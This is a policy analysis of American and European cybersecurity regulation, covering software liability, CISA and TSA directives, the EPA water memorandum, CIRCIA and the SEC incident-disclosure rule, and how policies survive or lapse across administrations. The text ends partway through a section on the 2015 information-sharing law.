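In almost every software licence, the maker disclaims responsibility for damage. If a hospital loses its patient records because a vendor shipped a product with a default password that attackers know, the hospital bears the loss under the usual licence.

Lawyers have discussed changing this since the 1980s. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a bipartisan group Congress set up to rethink American cyber policy, recommended liability for software makers. According to The Record's *The struggle for software liability*, the government has adopted roughly 80% of the commission's 82 recommendations, but not this one.

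In its 2023 strategy, the White House adopted software liability as policy. It argued that the market often rewards companies for shipping insecure products, and that large vendors use their market position to escape responsibility by contract. It wanted a law with three main elements: a ban on companies with market power disclaiming all liability, a higher standard of care for software in certain high-risk uses, and a safe harbour for companies that could show they developed and maintained their products securely. The White House wanted to base the safe harbour on current good practice, such as NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, and update it over time. Volunteers who write open-source components that end up in commercial products would not be liable.

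The administration could do almost none of this alone, because an agency can set conditions for its own suppliers but cannot rewrite the contracts between a software company and a hospital. In the strategy, the White House promised only to "work with Congress and the private sector" on legislation.

The main difficulty was defining careless development. Most participants in the debate preferred a negligence standard, under which a company is liable only if it failed to take reasonable precautions. In the example above, the hospital would have to show that a reasonable vendor would not have shipped that password. The alternative is strict liability, which applies to cars and makes a company pay for harm from a defect however careful it was. Critics of strict liability for software argue that it would ruin small developers and that no complex program is free of flaws.

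Negligence requires an agreed standard of reasonable care, and Just Security's *Bugs in the Software Liability Debate* (2023) argues that the evidence to set one did not exist. Researchers had not shown that any particular set of practices reduces harm to users, and some software licences make such research harder by forbidding customers to publish test results. Without evidence, companies could shape the standard to suit themselves. Security vendors might press for rules that oblige others to buy their products, and the largest firms might welcome heavy requirements that small rivals cannot afford. A simple rule, such as "ship no known vulnerabilities", could backfire if developers replaced well-studied components with obscure ones that nobody has examined.

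Another dispute was over who could sue. A lawyer quoted in Law360's *White House Strategy Prompts Debate Over Secure Software* expected businesses to sue their software suppliers aggressively after a breach if they could. Disagreement over whether private parties could sue had already helped stall a national privacy law in Congress.

The software industry's trade group BSA argued that liability would shift companies' attention from security to legal compliance. Opponents also said that it was unfair to punish a company for a flaw that a criminal deliberately exploits, and that customers can negotiate security terms or switch vendors. Advocates replied that few customers have any bargaining power against a large software company, and that car makers have survived product liability. The point about bargaining power is hard to rebut, but the comparison with cars is weaker because software products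 vary far more than cars do.

These disputes would have made a bill hard to write, but they do not fully explain why the administration never sent one to Congress. Just Security observed that trade groups had reacted to the 2023 strategy with surprising calm. The White House then waited a year before its Office of the National Cyber Director invited law professors to a symposium on software liability in March 2024 (ONCD 2024). Later that year an official there told The Record that all options were still open, including a standard set by a regulator instead of one developed by courts through lawsuits. The office expected to finish its consultations by the end of March 2025, more than two months after Biden's term ended. Harry Coker, the outgoing National Cyber Director, could offer the next administration and Congress only "a range of detailed potential policy approaches", as Federal News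 Network reported in *WH national cyber director finalizing software liability proposals*.

The proposed deal also gave the industry little reason to want a law. A safe harbour protects a company from lawsuits, and software companies' licences already gave them most of that protection. They would have needed a safe harbour only once Congress had exposed them to liability.

The change of government therefore ended a proposal that was not close to passing. Jim Dempsey, a Stanford policy adviser who favours some form of liability, had told The Record that nothing would happen for a few years.

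### The March 2026 strategy

On 6 March 2026 the White House replaced Biden's strategy with *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026). In *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"*, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine counted three pages of substance out of seven, against about 34 in 2023. The new strategy drops the plan to make software companies liable. It uses the word "liability" once, in a promise to streamline regulation to "reduce compliance burdens, address liability, and better align regulators and industry globally".

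The phrase "address liability" is vague, but next to a promise to reduce compliance burdens, it most naturally means limiting what companies can be sued or fined for. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross supported that reading a few days later when he said the government did not want to impose a compliance checklist on industry so that it could shift the blame to companies afterwards, according to The Record's *New White House cyber strategy pledges to ease regulations*. Cybersecurity Dive reported that fewer regulations had been the business community's biggest cybersecurity request to the administration.

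The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) found that each of the strategy's six pillars mirrors earlier government policy, including the one on offensive operations. Both administrations wanted to protect critical infrastructure, modernise federal networks and train more cybersecurity workers. Most of what the Trump administration dropped would have put new duties on companies. Besides liability, it dropped the call for mandatory security requirements for infrastructure operators and a plan to make cloud providers verify their customers' identities.

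Cairncross hinted at an effort to have AI companies build their systems to baseline security standards, but he did not name the standards. The White House also published the strategy without the accompanying action plan he had promised.

### The European Union's two laws

The European Union put similar ideas into two laws, which Teplinsky (2025) compared with the American proposal in *Dancing on the Third Rail*, a talk on software liability. The European Commission proposed both in September 2022, six months before Biden's strategy, and the EU adopted them in October 2024.

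The new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, and it counts software as a product, whether sold alone or inside a device. A company cannot exclude this liability by contract, and it can also be liable for harm caused by its failure to supply security updates. But only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm, such as injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. The hospital in the earlier example could not use the directive to recover its own losses, but a patient injured because the hospital's software failed could claim. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that come onto the market after that date.

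The Cyber Resilience Act is closer to Biden's attestation requirement, except that it covers nearly everyone who sells connected products in the EU, not just the government's suppliers. Manufacturers must design hardware and software securely and fix flaws for a support period that normally lasts at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The act applies directly, without national laws to implement it. Under the adopted timetable, manufacturers must report actively exploited flaws from 11 September 2026 and meet most other duties from 11 December 2027.

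Both laws are much harder to undo than an OMB memorandum. The Commission would have to propose a repeal, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments would have to agree to it, so an election in one country cannot end either law. Neither has been tested much yet, because the Commission that took office in December 2024 kept the same president, Ursula von der Leyen. Delay is more likely than repeal, since legislators can postpone a duty more easily before companies have had to meet it. The Commission proposed such a delay for parts of the EU's AI Act in November 2025.

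American companies that sell in Europe have to comply with European rules whatever Washington decides. Experts told The Record that strict European rules might lead the industry to ask Congress for a milder American law. So far, senators have proposed both limiting liability and extending it. In *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, the privacy group EPIC opposes a Senate proposal to limit the liability of major technology firms and the states' power to act against them. In October 2026 Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents, as Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*.

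## Mandates that rest on a statute: CISA's directives and the rules for pipelines and water

Biden's attestation requirement for software vendors had no statute of its own. In the same years, two parts of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used powers that Congress had explicitly granted to impose security duties. CISA ordered civilian agencies to fix weaknesses in their own systems, and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) ordered pipeline companies to protect theirs. The second Trump administration has kept those duties. In 2023, the EPA tried to impose security duties on drinking water systems by reinterpreting older rules, but it gave up after seven months, while Biden was still president.

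### How CISA orders other agencies to fix a flaw

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 authorised the Secretary of Homeland Security to issue binding operational directives, which are compulsory instructions to federal agencies on protecting their information and systems. CISA writes them for the department. The directives do not cover national security systems or certain military and intelligence systems, and they place no direct duty on private companies.

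CISA's best-known directive is 22-01, issued in November 2021. According to CISA's *BOD 22-01*, attackers had used fewer than 4% of all publicly known software flaws. The usual severity scores don't account for whether attackers have used a flaw, so an agency that relied on them could spend months on flaws that nobody would ever exploit. CISA therefore set up a public catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. It adds a flaw if the flaw has a number in the CVE list (the standard public register of software flaws), there is reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and there is a clear remedy, usually a vendor update.

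Civilian agencies then had two weeks to fix the flaw on all their systems, including those that contractors ran. They had six months if the flaw's CVE number was from before 2021. CISA granted no waivers, and an agency that could not fix a product in time had to isolate it or remove it from the network.

This was strict on paper, but CISA did not penalise agencies that missed a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. Agencies had to report their progress, and CISA had to send a yearly status report to the Secretary of Homeland Security, the director of OMB and the National Cyber Director. An agency that fell behind risked little more than some embarrassment in front of OMB, which reviews its budget.

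The catalogue also gained users outside CISA's authority. CISA recommended it to every organisation, and security companies such as Qualys, Tenable and Rapid7 built it into products that scan networks for flaws. The list was free to use, and many private security teams probably wanted it to continue.

### What became of directive 22-01

On 10 June 2026 CISA issued directive 26-04, which revoked directive 22-01 and a 2019 directive on internet-facing systems (Smith, 2026, *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*). CISA (2026) described the change to agencies as a way to harmonise and improve the two.

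The catalogue survives as one of four tests. An agency must now ask whether the affected system is exposed to the internet, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether an attacker could automate the whole attack, and whether a successful attack would give total control of the system. If at least three of the answers are yes, the agency has three days to fix the flaw. That includes a flaw that would let an automated attack take full control of an exposed mail server, even if CISA knows of no attacker who has used it. Other flaws can wait 14 days or longer. When CISA tried the scheme on agencies' flaws, about 1% needed a fix within three days and more than 60% could wait for the next system update, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. CISA gave agencies 180 days to adapt, until 7 December 2026.

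Directive 22-01 no longer exists, but the policy counts as kept. It ran unchanged for almost 17 months under the new administration, and CISA then shortened the deadline for the most dangerous flaws and relaxed it for many others. The revocation was maintenance, like much of Reagan's mass revocation of executive orders in 1986. CISA did more maintenance in January 2026, when it closed ten emergency directives from 2019 to 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Closes Ten Emergency Directives After Federal Cyber Reviews* reported that CISA had found that agencies had completed the work or that 22-01 already covered it. CISA ended twelve directives in half a year but gave up very little, so a simple count would overstate the change.

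### Whether agencies obey

In September 2026 the DHS inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, published a report on a different directive, 25-01. CISA had issued it in December 2024, a month before the change of government, and had given agencies until June 2025 to apply a set of secure settings to their cloud software. According to *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026), 88 of 102 agencies had not applied all the required settings at the deadline, and 78 still had not by February 2026.

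This was a demanding measure, because an agency that missed one setting failed just like an agency that had done nothing. But some of the missing settings were basic, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login. The report covered cloud settings, not the catalogue of exploited flaws, so it does not show how well agencies obeyed 22-01.

The inspector general concluded that CISA lacks the authority to make agencies carry out its directives fully and on time. Agencies are legally required to comply, but Congress gave CISA no effective way to enforce that requirement. CISA, which has lost many of its staff since 2025, can only ask, remind and report. This weakness predates the second Trump administration, so directive 25-01 was hard to enforce even before the change of government.

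In October 2026 a coalition of outside experts urged CISA to issue a directive on agencies' operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and valves (Starks, 2026, *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT*). Government auditors had found that agencies were not taking the steps already required of them for these systems, which suggests that they would not follow a new directive either.

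### Pipelines: an emergency power, renewed every year

Before 2021, TSA had only voluntary cybersecurity guidelines for pipelines, and it did not track which companies followed them. In May 2021, a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline caused a week-long shutdown of 5,500 miles of fuel pipelines serving the East Coast, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026).

TSA issued its first directive before the end of the month. Operators of critical pipelines had to report cyber incidents to CISA, appoint a coordinator available at any hour, and look for gaps in their defences. A second directive in July required specific protective measures.

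TSA could move this fast because Congress has explicitly allowed it to skip public notice and comment when its administrator determines that a directive must come out immediately to protect transport security. The main check on this power, according to DHS's *Ratification of Security Directives* (2025), is that a directive can last no more than 90 days unless the Transportation Security Oversight Board ratifies it. The board consists of the heads of five departments and the Director of National Intelligence, or their deputies, along with someone from the National Security Council. All of them serve under the president, so the board would not stop an administration from keeping a directive or dropping one.

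TSA also set each directive to expire after about a year, which makes the policy fragile because it ends if the agency does nothing. Under Biden, TSA renewed both directives every year and used the renewals to change them. It extended the deadline for reporting incidents from 12 hours to 24 and replaced much of the detailed list of measures with required outcomes. An operator now writes its own plan for reaching those outcomes, gets TSA's approval, and reports each year on how it will test whether the measures work. TSA told GAO that it had revised the directives with feedback from the industry. The yearly renewals gave companies a regular chance to get requirements softened, which probably gave them less reason to try to end the whole policy.

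On 17 January 2025, three days before Trump's inauguration, DHS published a notice that the board had ratified the latest versions of the directives. The board had ratified them the previous summer, and they were due to expire on 29 May and 27 July 2025, so the new administration could have ended both by letting the dates pass. CyberScoop's *TSA extends cyber requirements for pipeline owners* therefore overstated the effect when it described this as locking in the directives ahead of the transition. But the board had made renewal easier. If TSA changed only the expiry date, its administrator just had to document that the threat still justified the directive and notify the board.

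On the scale used here, the new administration kept the directives, and it renewed them early. TSA's list of directives shows new versions of both dated 3 May 2025. In January 2026 TSA (2026) filed a justification for the paperwork that the second series requires of operators, and in June the Congressional Research Service still described the directives as placing duties on companies.

The permanent rule has not got as far, and as of June 2026 TSA had not finished it. TSA asked for early comments in 2022 and published a proposal, *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management* (2024), on 7 November 2024, two days after Trump won the election. The comment period ended on 5 February 2025, after Trump took office. The rule would cover about 293 companies and public bodies: 115 pipeline systems, 73 freight railroads, 34 passenger railroads and transit agencies, and 71 long-distance bus operators, which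 would have lighter duties. TSA estimated the cost at $2.14 billion over ten years. The Congressional Research Service thought that Trump's instructions to cut regulatory burdens might delay the rule further.

Congress wrote the emergency power for measures that cannot wait, so the longer TSA relies on it, the easier it becomes for a company to argue in court that the agency has had time to issue an ordinary rule. A future administration could also end the pipeline duties by letting them lapse, which it could not do with a final rule.

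The Coast Guard, also part of DHS, published a final cybersecurity rule for US-flagged ships, ports and offshore facilities on 17 January 2025, three days before Trump took office. The rule took effect on 16 July. Ship and port operators must report cyber incidents, train their staff and, by July 2027, submit a cybersecurity plan for approval. The rule adds an estimated $1.2 billion to the cost of earlier requirements. Congress could have cancelled such a recent rule under the Congressional Review Act but did not. The Coast Guard had written it under a 2002 law on maritime security and applied it only to operators who already needed security plans under that law. The Coast Guard may still weaken the rule, since it has asked for comments on giving ships another two to five years to comply.

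### Water: a new reading of an old rule

The EPA regulates about 150,000 public water systems, mostly through the states. Its drinking water rules require states to inspect these systems every few years in a sanitary survey, which covers matters such as the water source, treatment, pumps and operation. In March 2023 the agency sent the states a memorandum interpreting these rules to include the cybersecurity of the equipment that runs a water system. State inspectors would have had to look for weaknesses and make utilities fix the significant ones. The EPA treated the memorandum as an explanation of existing duties, so it issued it without notice and comment.

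Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, and two national associations of water utilities joined them. They argued that the EPA had exceeded its powers and had created a new duty without following the required procedure. A 2018 law offered some evidence that Congress had wanted something narrower. It required water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their own risks, including risks to their computer systems, and to certify to the EPA that they had done so, but it did not tell states to inspect the results.

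In July 2023 a federal appeals court stayed the memorandum while it considered the case, and in October the EPA withdrew it. The court never decided whether the agency's reading of its rules was lawful. The memorandum therefore counts as revoked, but by the administration that wrote it. Starks reported that hackers attacked industrial equipment in the water sector in the summer of 2026. The EPA never got to try inspections, which might not have prevented the attacks.

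### Why the EPA failed where TSA succeeded

TSA and the EPA both moved quickly to regulate outside parties without notice and comment. The main difference is that Congress had explicitly allowed TSA to skip the procedure in an emergency. The EPA had to argue that it was adding no new requirements, which was hard to maintain when state inspectors would be checking something they had not checked before.

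The number and kind of organisations affected also mattered. TSA was regulating a fairly small group of large companies soon after an attack that had cut fuel supplies, and it could negotiate with them at each renewal. The EPA's memorandum would have affected every state drinking water programme and thousands of utilities, many of them small and short of money. States are also unusually capable opponents, because they have their own lawyers and can present a case as a defence of their authority.

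CISA's directives burden outsiders the least, but they still create some work for them. Directive 26-04 does not bind contractors, but CISA told agencies to review their contracts with companies that run systems for them, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that approves cloud services for government use, told providers to adopt matching rules by 7 December 2026. Companies can avoid these burdens by not selling to the government, which is probably one reason CISA has not faced the kind of lawsuit that stopped the EPA.

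### Do these mandates survive because they demand little?

The new administration may have kept these policies because they demand little of anyone, rather than because of their legal authority. Three quarters of agencies were still failing to comply with the cloud directive eight months after its deadline, and nothing happened to them. Directive 26-04 lets most flaws wait for the next update. A president has no reason to revoke an instruction that agencies can ignore, and a policy that survives for this reason may not be achieving much.

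The objection is weaker for pipelines. Operators need TSA's approval for their security plans and must keep testing their defences, and TSA can impose civil penalties. The Coast Guard's rule will cost the shipping industry over a billion dollars. The administration let both sets of rules continue while cutting regulation elsewhere.

The software attestations demanded little, but OMB still ended them with a memorandum. TSA's pipeline directives were no harder to end, since the administration only had to let them expire. A clear statute therefore explains why nobody defeated the directives in court better than it explains why Trump's officials renewed them. The officials probably renewed them because they shared the aim. An attack had shown what could happen without the directives, and the companies had already spent four years adapting to them.

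## Duties to report cyber incidents: Congress's rule and the SEC's rule

Pipeline operators have had to report cyber incidents to CISA since 2021, but most other companies that run critical infrastructure have no such duty yet. Congress tried to create one in March 2022 with CIRCIA, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act. In July 2023 the SEC adopted a rule that requires listed companies to tell investors about serious cyber incidents. Statutes are harder to undo than rules, but by November 2026 no company had yet had to file a report under CIRCIA, while the SEC's rule had applied for almost three years.

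| | CIRCIA | SEC rule |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A statute on this subject, with details left to CISA | The SEC's general power over what listed companies disclose |
| Who reports | Organisations in 16 critical infrastructure sectors that fit CISA's definition | Listed companies |
| Deadline | 72 hours after reasonably believing a serious incident has occurred; 24 hours after paying a ransom | Four business days after deciding that the incident is material |
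| Who reads the report | CISA | Anyone |
| Status in November 2026 | Final rule under White House review | In force |

Suppose a listed power company realises on a Friday evening that intruders have locked its control systems. Under CIRCIA, it would have until Monday evening to tell CISA. If it paid a ransom at noon on Tuesday, it would have to report the payment by noon on Wednesday. Its SEC deadline would depend on when it decided that the attack was material, meaning important to a reasonable investor, and it could not delay that decision unreasonably. If it decided on Monday that the attack was material, it would have to tell the public by that Friday.

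### What Congress fixed and what it left to CISA

The SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline attacks led to CIRCIA by raising concerns that voluntary reporting left the government unaware of major incidents, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a few weeks before the law passed, also raised fears that the war could lead to attacks on American infrastructure.

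Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, explain that the statute itself sets the two deadlines and several protections for companies that report. For example, the public cannot obtain the reports through freedom of information requests, and sending one does not waive legal privilege. CISA cannot change any of this by rule. When companies complained at public meetings in June 2026 that 72 hours was too short for everything CISA wanted to know, officials did not offer more time but said a company could report what it knew and send the rest later.

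CISA would also gain more power over private companies than it has over federal agencies, which can ignore its directives without penalty. Poireault (2026) reports in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for Sweeping New Cyber Reporting Rules* that CISA will be able to subpoena companies that do not comply and refer them to the Justice Department.

Congress let CISA decide who must report and what counts as an incident. The statute defines a "covered entity" as an organisation in a critical infrastructure sector that meets the definition CISA adopts in its final rule. CISA's April 2024 proposal covered every organisation in the 16 sectors too large to count as a small business, and smaller ones that met a criterion for their sector, such as certain hospitals and defence contractors. One security executive quoted by Poireault put the total at about 316,000.

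Many speakers at the meetings wanted CISA to drop the size test. Under the proposal, a large hotel group, for instance, would have to report because it is large and belongs to a critical infrastructure sector (commercial facilities). Without the size test, it would have to report only if CISA wrote another criterion that covered it.

The definition of an incident matters as much. CISA proposed four triggers:

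- a substantial loss of the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data
- a serious effect on safety and resilience
- a significant disruption of operations
- a significant compromise through a third party

The reporting duty would cover incidents even if they affected only systems that were not critical infrastructure. A water utility might have to report a serious attack on its billing system even if the water kept flowing. If CISA limited the duty to systems that run the physical service, the utility would not have to report that attack.

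A new government can narrow the law without repealing it by writing definitions that excuse most companies and most incidents, while keeping both deadlines as Congress wrote them. This would not need a vote in Congress, and opponents would find it hard to win in court because Congress told CISA to write the definitions. There must be some limit, since a definition that covered almost nobody would defeat the law's purpose, but CISA could probably cut the number of covered organisations by a large fraction before reaching it.

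### From the proposal to White House review

CISA published its proposal on 4 April 2024, two years after the law passed. It received hundreds of comments, many asking for a narrower scope and less overlap with other rules. The rule was still unfinished when Biden left office.

The statute required a final rule by October 2025. A month before that deadline, the government's list of planned rules gave a new target of May 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rule for Critical Infrastructure*. CISA missed both dates. In February 2026 it announced a new round of public meetings, which a lapse in DHS funding delayed until June. About 250 people attended the 15 June meeting, where speakers from local government, health care, car making and construction asked CISA to ease the requirements, according to Bloomberg Government's *Health, Auto Sectors Call for Limits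 on Cyber Reporting Rule* (2026). In July the government moved the target to September.

On 1 October 2026, CISA sent a draft final rule to OMB, whose review can take up to 90 days. Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the rule was still pending on 10 November. On 9 November, CISA introduced a more detailed incident reporting form but did not indicate whether companies would use it under CIRCIA.

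The draft is not public, so nobody outside the government knows how much narrower it is. Companies can still ask for meetings with OMB. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, advised them to ask soon because OMB has often cleared final rules within a few weeks. Fein and colleagues, lawyers at Covington & Burling, expected few substantial changes. At the June meetings, CISA's officials never promised to narrow the rule. They repeatedly asked critics for exact wording and objective criteria, which suggests they wanted to clarify the rule more than narrow it.

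The main effect of the change of government so far has been delay. The delay does not prove that the new administration was hostile to the rule, because Biden's officials also took two years to produce a proposal and the funding lapse added several months. But the companies have gained more than a year beyond the statutory deadline without anyone having to defend a decision to give it to them. CISA must still write the rule after missing the deadline, but the reporting duty did not take effect automatically. Of the seven outcome labels, "hollowed out" comes closest for now, since the law is valid but does not yet work. If OMB clears a rule close to the proposal, the right label will be "kept"; if CISA has cut the definitions heavily, it will be "narrowed".

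A rule that Trump's officials finish may be safer than one rushed out by Biden's officials in December 2024 would have been, because the new Congress could have cancelled the earlier rule under the Congressional Review Act. A rule published in late 2026 or early 2027 will be too old for Congress to cancel under that Act by the time the next president takes office in January 2029, and officials of both parties will have worked on it.

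### The SEC's rule and the attempts to end it

The SEC adopted its rule on reporting cyber incidents without an instruction from Congress, relying on its general power to decide what listed companies must disclose. The commissioners approved it by three votes to two, with Republicans Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda voting against it. The president chooses the chair of the five-seat commission and nominates new members as terms end, so the majority usually changes soon after the presidency changes parties.

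The SEC's rule requires two main kinds of disclosure. Under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for announcing important events between regular reports, a company must disclose a material cyber incident within four business days. Under Item 106 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's general list of required disclosures, it must also describe each year how it manages cybersecurity risks. A company may delay an incident filing only if the Attorney General finds that publishing the news at once would seriously endanger the public or the nation's security, according to Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident*.

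According to LexBlog, Uyeda objected that a company would have to predict an incident's effects and then keep revising its filing, which it does not have to do after announcing a merger. In November 2023 two Republicans, Representative Andrew Garbarino and Senator Thom Tillis, introduced a resolution to cancel the SEC's rule under the Congressional Review Act. It did not pass, and Biden would almost certainly have vetoed it. When Republicans took control of Congress and the White House in January 2025, they could easily have cancelled a newer rule, but this one was about a year and a half old, too old for the Act's fast procedure.

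Garbarino did not oppose all incident reporting. He later chaired a hearing on CISA's proposal and opened it by recalling that Congress had become aware of gaps in incident reporting, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's record. Many companies also distinguish between reporting incidents to the government and disclosing them to the public.

In May 2025 five financial trade groups, including the American Bankers Association, asked the SEC to drop the rule's incident filing requirements for both American and foreign companies (SIFMA, *Petition for Rulemaking on the Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance*, 2025). Their arguments matched concerns Peirce and Uyeda had raised earlier, according to DLA Piper's *The Future of the SEC’s Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules* (2025).

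Paul Atkins, Trump's SEC chair, then opened a wider review in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026). He asked the public how to focus disclosure on what is material, with comments due by 13 April 2026. Uyeda suggested simplifying the yearly description of cybersecurity, according to JD Supra's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures*. A group of trade associations, including the community bankers' association ICBA, went further and asked the SEC to rescind both parts of the rule (ICBA, 2026).

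The SEC has not yet acted on these requests. In the spring of 2026 it issued several proposals to reduce the burdens on listed companies, including one to rescind Biden's climate disclosure rules. WilmerHale's *SEC Rulemaking Updates Capital Markets Edition* (2026) does not cover the cyber rule, and the SEC appears not to have proposed any change to it since. Even with the votes, the SEC would have to take a repeal through notice and comment, and its staff have been busy with plans that Atkins considers more important.

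### The end of the SolarWinds case

An agency can also weaken a rule by not enforcing it. In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, over what investors were told about the company's security before and after the 2020 attack. On 20 November 2025 the SEC and both defendants agreed to end the case permanently.

The SEC's dismissal of its SolarWinds case is weak evidence that the new majority is retreating from the 2023 rule, because the case concerned statements made before the rule existed. A judge had already thrown out most of the claims in July 2024, while Biden was president, leaving only a narrow set of fraud claims (Parker Poe, *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action*, 2025). In its own notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the SEC attributed the dismissal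 to "the exercise of its discretion" and added that it did not necessarily reflect the commission's position on other cases.

The SEC rule therefore counts as kept. If the SEC stopped penalising companies that file late or not at all, that would be a better sign that the rule is being hollowed out.

### Secrecy, publicity and the risk of helping attackers

The case for reporting to the government is that a single victim seldom sees the whole attack. A utility might take an unusual intrusion for an isolated incident, but if three utilities report the same one in a week, CISA can recognise a campaign and warn other utilities. The bankers' groups accept much of this argument. According to American Banker's *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule*, a senior official at the American Bankers Association praised the 2015 information-sharing law and called reports to federal regulators appropriate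 because they are not public.

Critics of CIRCIA therefore mostly object to how much reporting it requires, which they fear will overwhelm CISA with trivial incidents. This objection is stronger than it was in 2024, because CISA has since lost many of the people who would read the reports. Some speakers at the June meetings also worried that CISA would hold descriptions of many companies' systems and unfixed weaknesses, which a single theft could expose. CISA's officials took this concern seriously and invited suggestions for how to request less information. A shorter report would address it without excusing any company from reporting.

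By contrast, critics of the SEC rule object to public disclosure itself, so a narrower definition would not satisfy them. In their petition, the financial groups argued that public filings conflict with confidential reporting, that the exception allowing delays is too narrow and hinders investigations, and that the rule has confused the market. ICBA and its allies added that the required disclosures could give attackers a roadmap.

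The argument that disclosure gives attackers a roadmap is weak for incident filings, because the SEC does not require technical details that would impede a company's response. The timing argument is better, because a company may not have removed the intruders after four days of deciding what to file, and the filing can show them and other criminals that it is vulnerable.

But American Banker pointed out that if the SEC removed its rule, as the banks propose, regulators would still learn about a serious hack at a bank and investors would not. American securities law does not require companies to announce every important event promptly, so a company could say nothing for months while its executives knew the shares were worth less. Letting more companies delay a filing while intruders are still in their systems would address the objection about timing and still inform investors, but the trade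 groups asked the SEC to remove the rule completely.

### Why "harmonisation" is a reason to keep a rule and a reason to cut one

Officials of both administrations have promised to harmonise cyber rules, making overlapping requirements consistent so that companies do not have to repeat the same work. The complaint about duplication is justified. *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey 2026) cites a government count of 22 federal agencies that require incident reports, using 13 forms and 10 websites. Only three accept another agency's form. Companies may also have to report to each state where customers lost data, and to foreign governments.

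In 2024 Biden's National Cyber Director, Harry Coker, said that some security officers spent 30 to 50% of their time on compliance (The Record, *White House cyber czar touts regulatory harmonization bill advancing through Congress*). In March 2025 leaders of both parties on a House subcommittee agreed that harmonising cyber regulations was vital to national security (Mondaq, *Cyber Regulatory Harmonization*). Representatives of three infrastructure sectors were still complaining to GAO about conflicting and redundant rules (Geller, 2026, *GAO report spotlights industry’s concerns about overlapping cybersecurity regulations*).

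The agreement is possible because the word covers two opposite remedies. One is for agencies to accept each other's reports, which is an argument for a broad central rule that other agencies can use. The other is to abolish any rule that overlaps with another.

In March 2026, Trump's National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, wanted to check that incident reporting made sense to industry and was "not overly burdensome", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Leader Explores Changes in Incident Reporting Rules* (2026). He has also mentioned a possible review of the SEC's rule, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). But in September he defended CIRCIA, saying that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting it to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). ICBA and its allies told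 the SEC that its rule conflicted with the administration's new cyber strategy, which promises to streamline regulation.

Healey argues that harmonisation will fail until governments decide what each report is for, because a report's purpose determines its contents and deadline. By that test, the SEC rule mostly does not duplicate CIRCIA. CISA needs technical details quickly so that it can warn other targets, while investors need to know the likely effect on the business and can wait a few days longer. Investors do not see confidential reports to CISA, so removing the SEC rule would save companies some work by giving up the purpose of informing them. That may be defensible, but calling it "harmonisation" is misleading. The same question of purpose arises for the incident reports that some states now require from AI developers.

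CIRCIA's claim to harmonise reporting depends on an exception that Congress wrote into it. A company need not report to CISA if it must already give another federal agency substantially similar information on a similar timetable, and that agency has agreed to share the reports with CISA. A report to CISA does not excuse a company from reporting to anyone else. In its 2024 proposal, CISA did not name any existing requirement that would qualify for the exception, so CIRCIA as proposed would have added another report for companies that already report elsewhere. At the June meetings, officials promised to coordinate with other agencies but did not commit to relaxing the "substantially similar" test.

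One simple check on the final rule is whether it spares defence contractors from reporting the same incident twice. The proposal covers about 72,000 contractors and subcontractors that already report incidents to the Defense Department, according to Poireault. That is nearly a quarter of the organisations it is estimated to cover. An agreement between CISA and the Defense Department to share those reports could spare contractors a second report without losing any information.

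## How a policy ends without repeal: expiry dates, budgets and staff

CIRCIA's reporting duty was held up for more than a year without the law being repealed. Politicians can also stop a policy already in effect without repealing it, by letting it expire, cutting the staff who carry it out, or leaving a board without members.

### The 2015 information-sharing law

When Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in December 2015, it set the law to expire on 30 September 2025. The law encourages companies to share signs of an attack, such as the address of a malicious website, with one another and with the government. By 2025 it had wide support. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted that 52 industry organisations had asked Congress to renew it, and that a House committee voted unanimously on 3 September 2025 to extend it to 2035. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross called the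 law "vital" and said the White House wanted a ten-year renewal without amendments, according to The Record's *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says* (2025). (Lawyers and reporters often call the law "CISA 2015", though the agency did not exist until 2018.)

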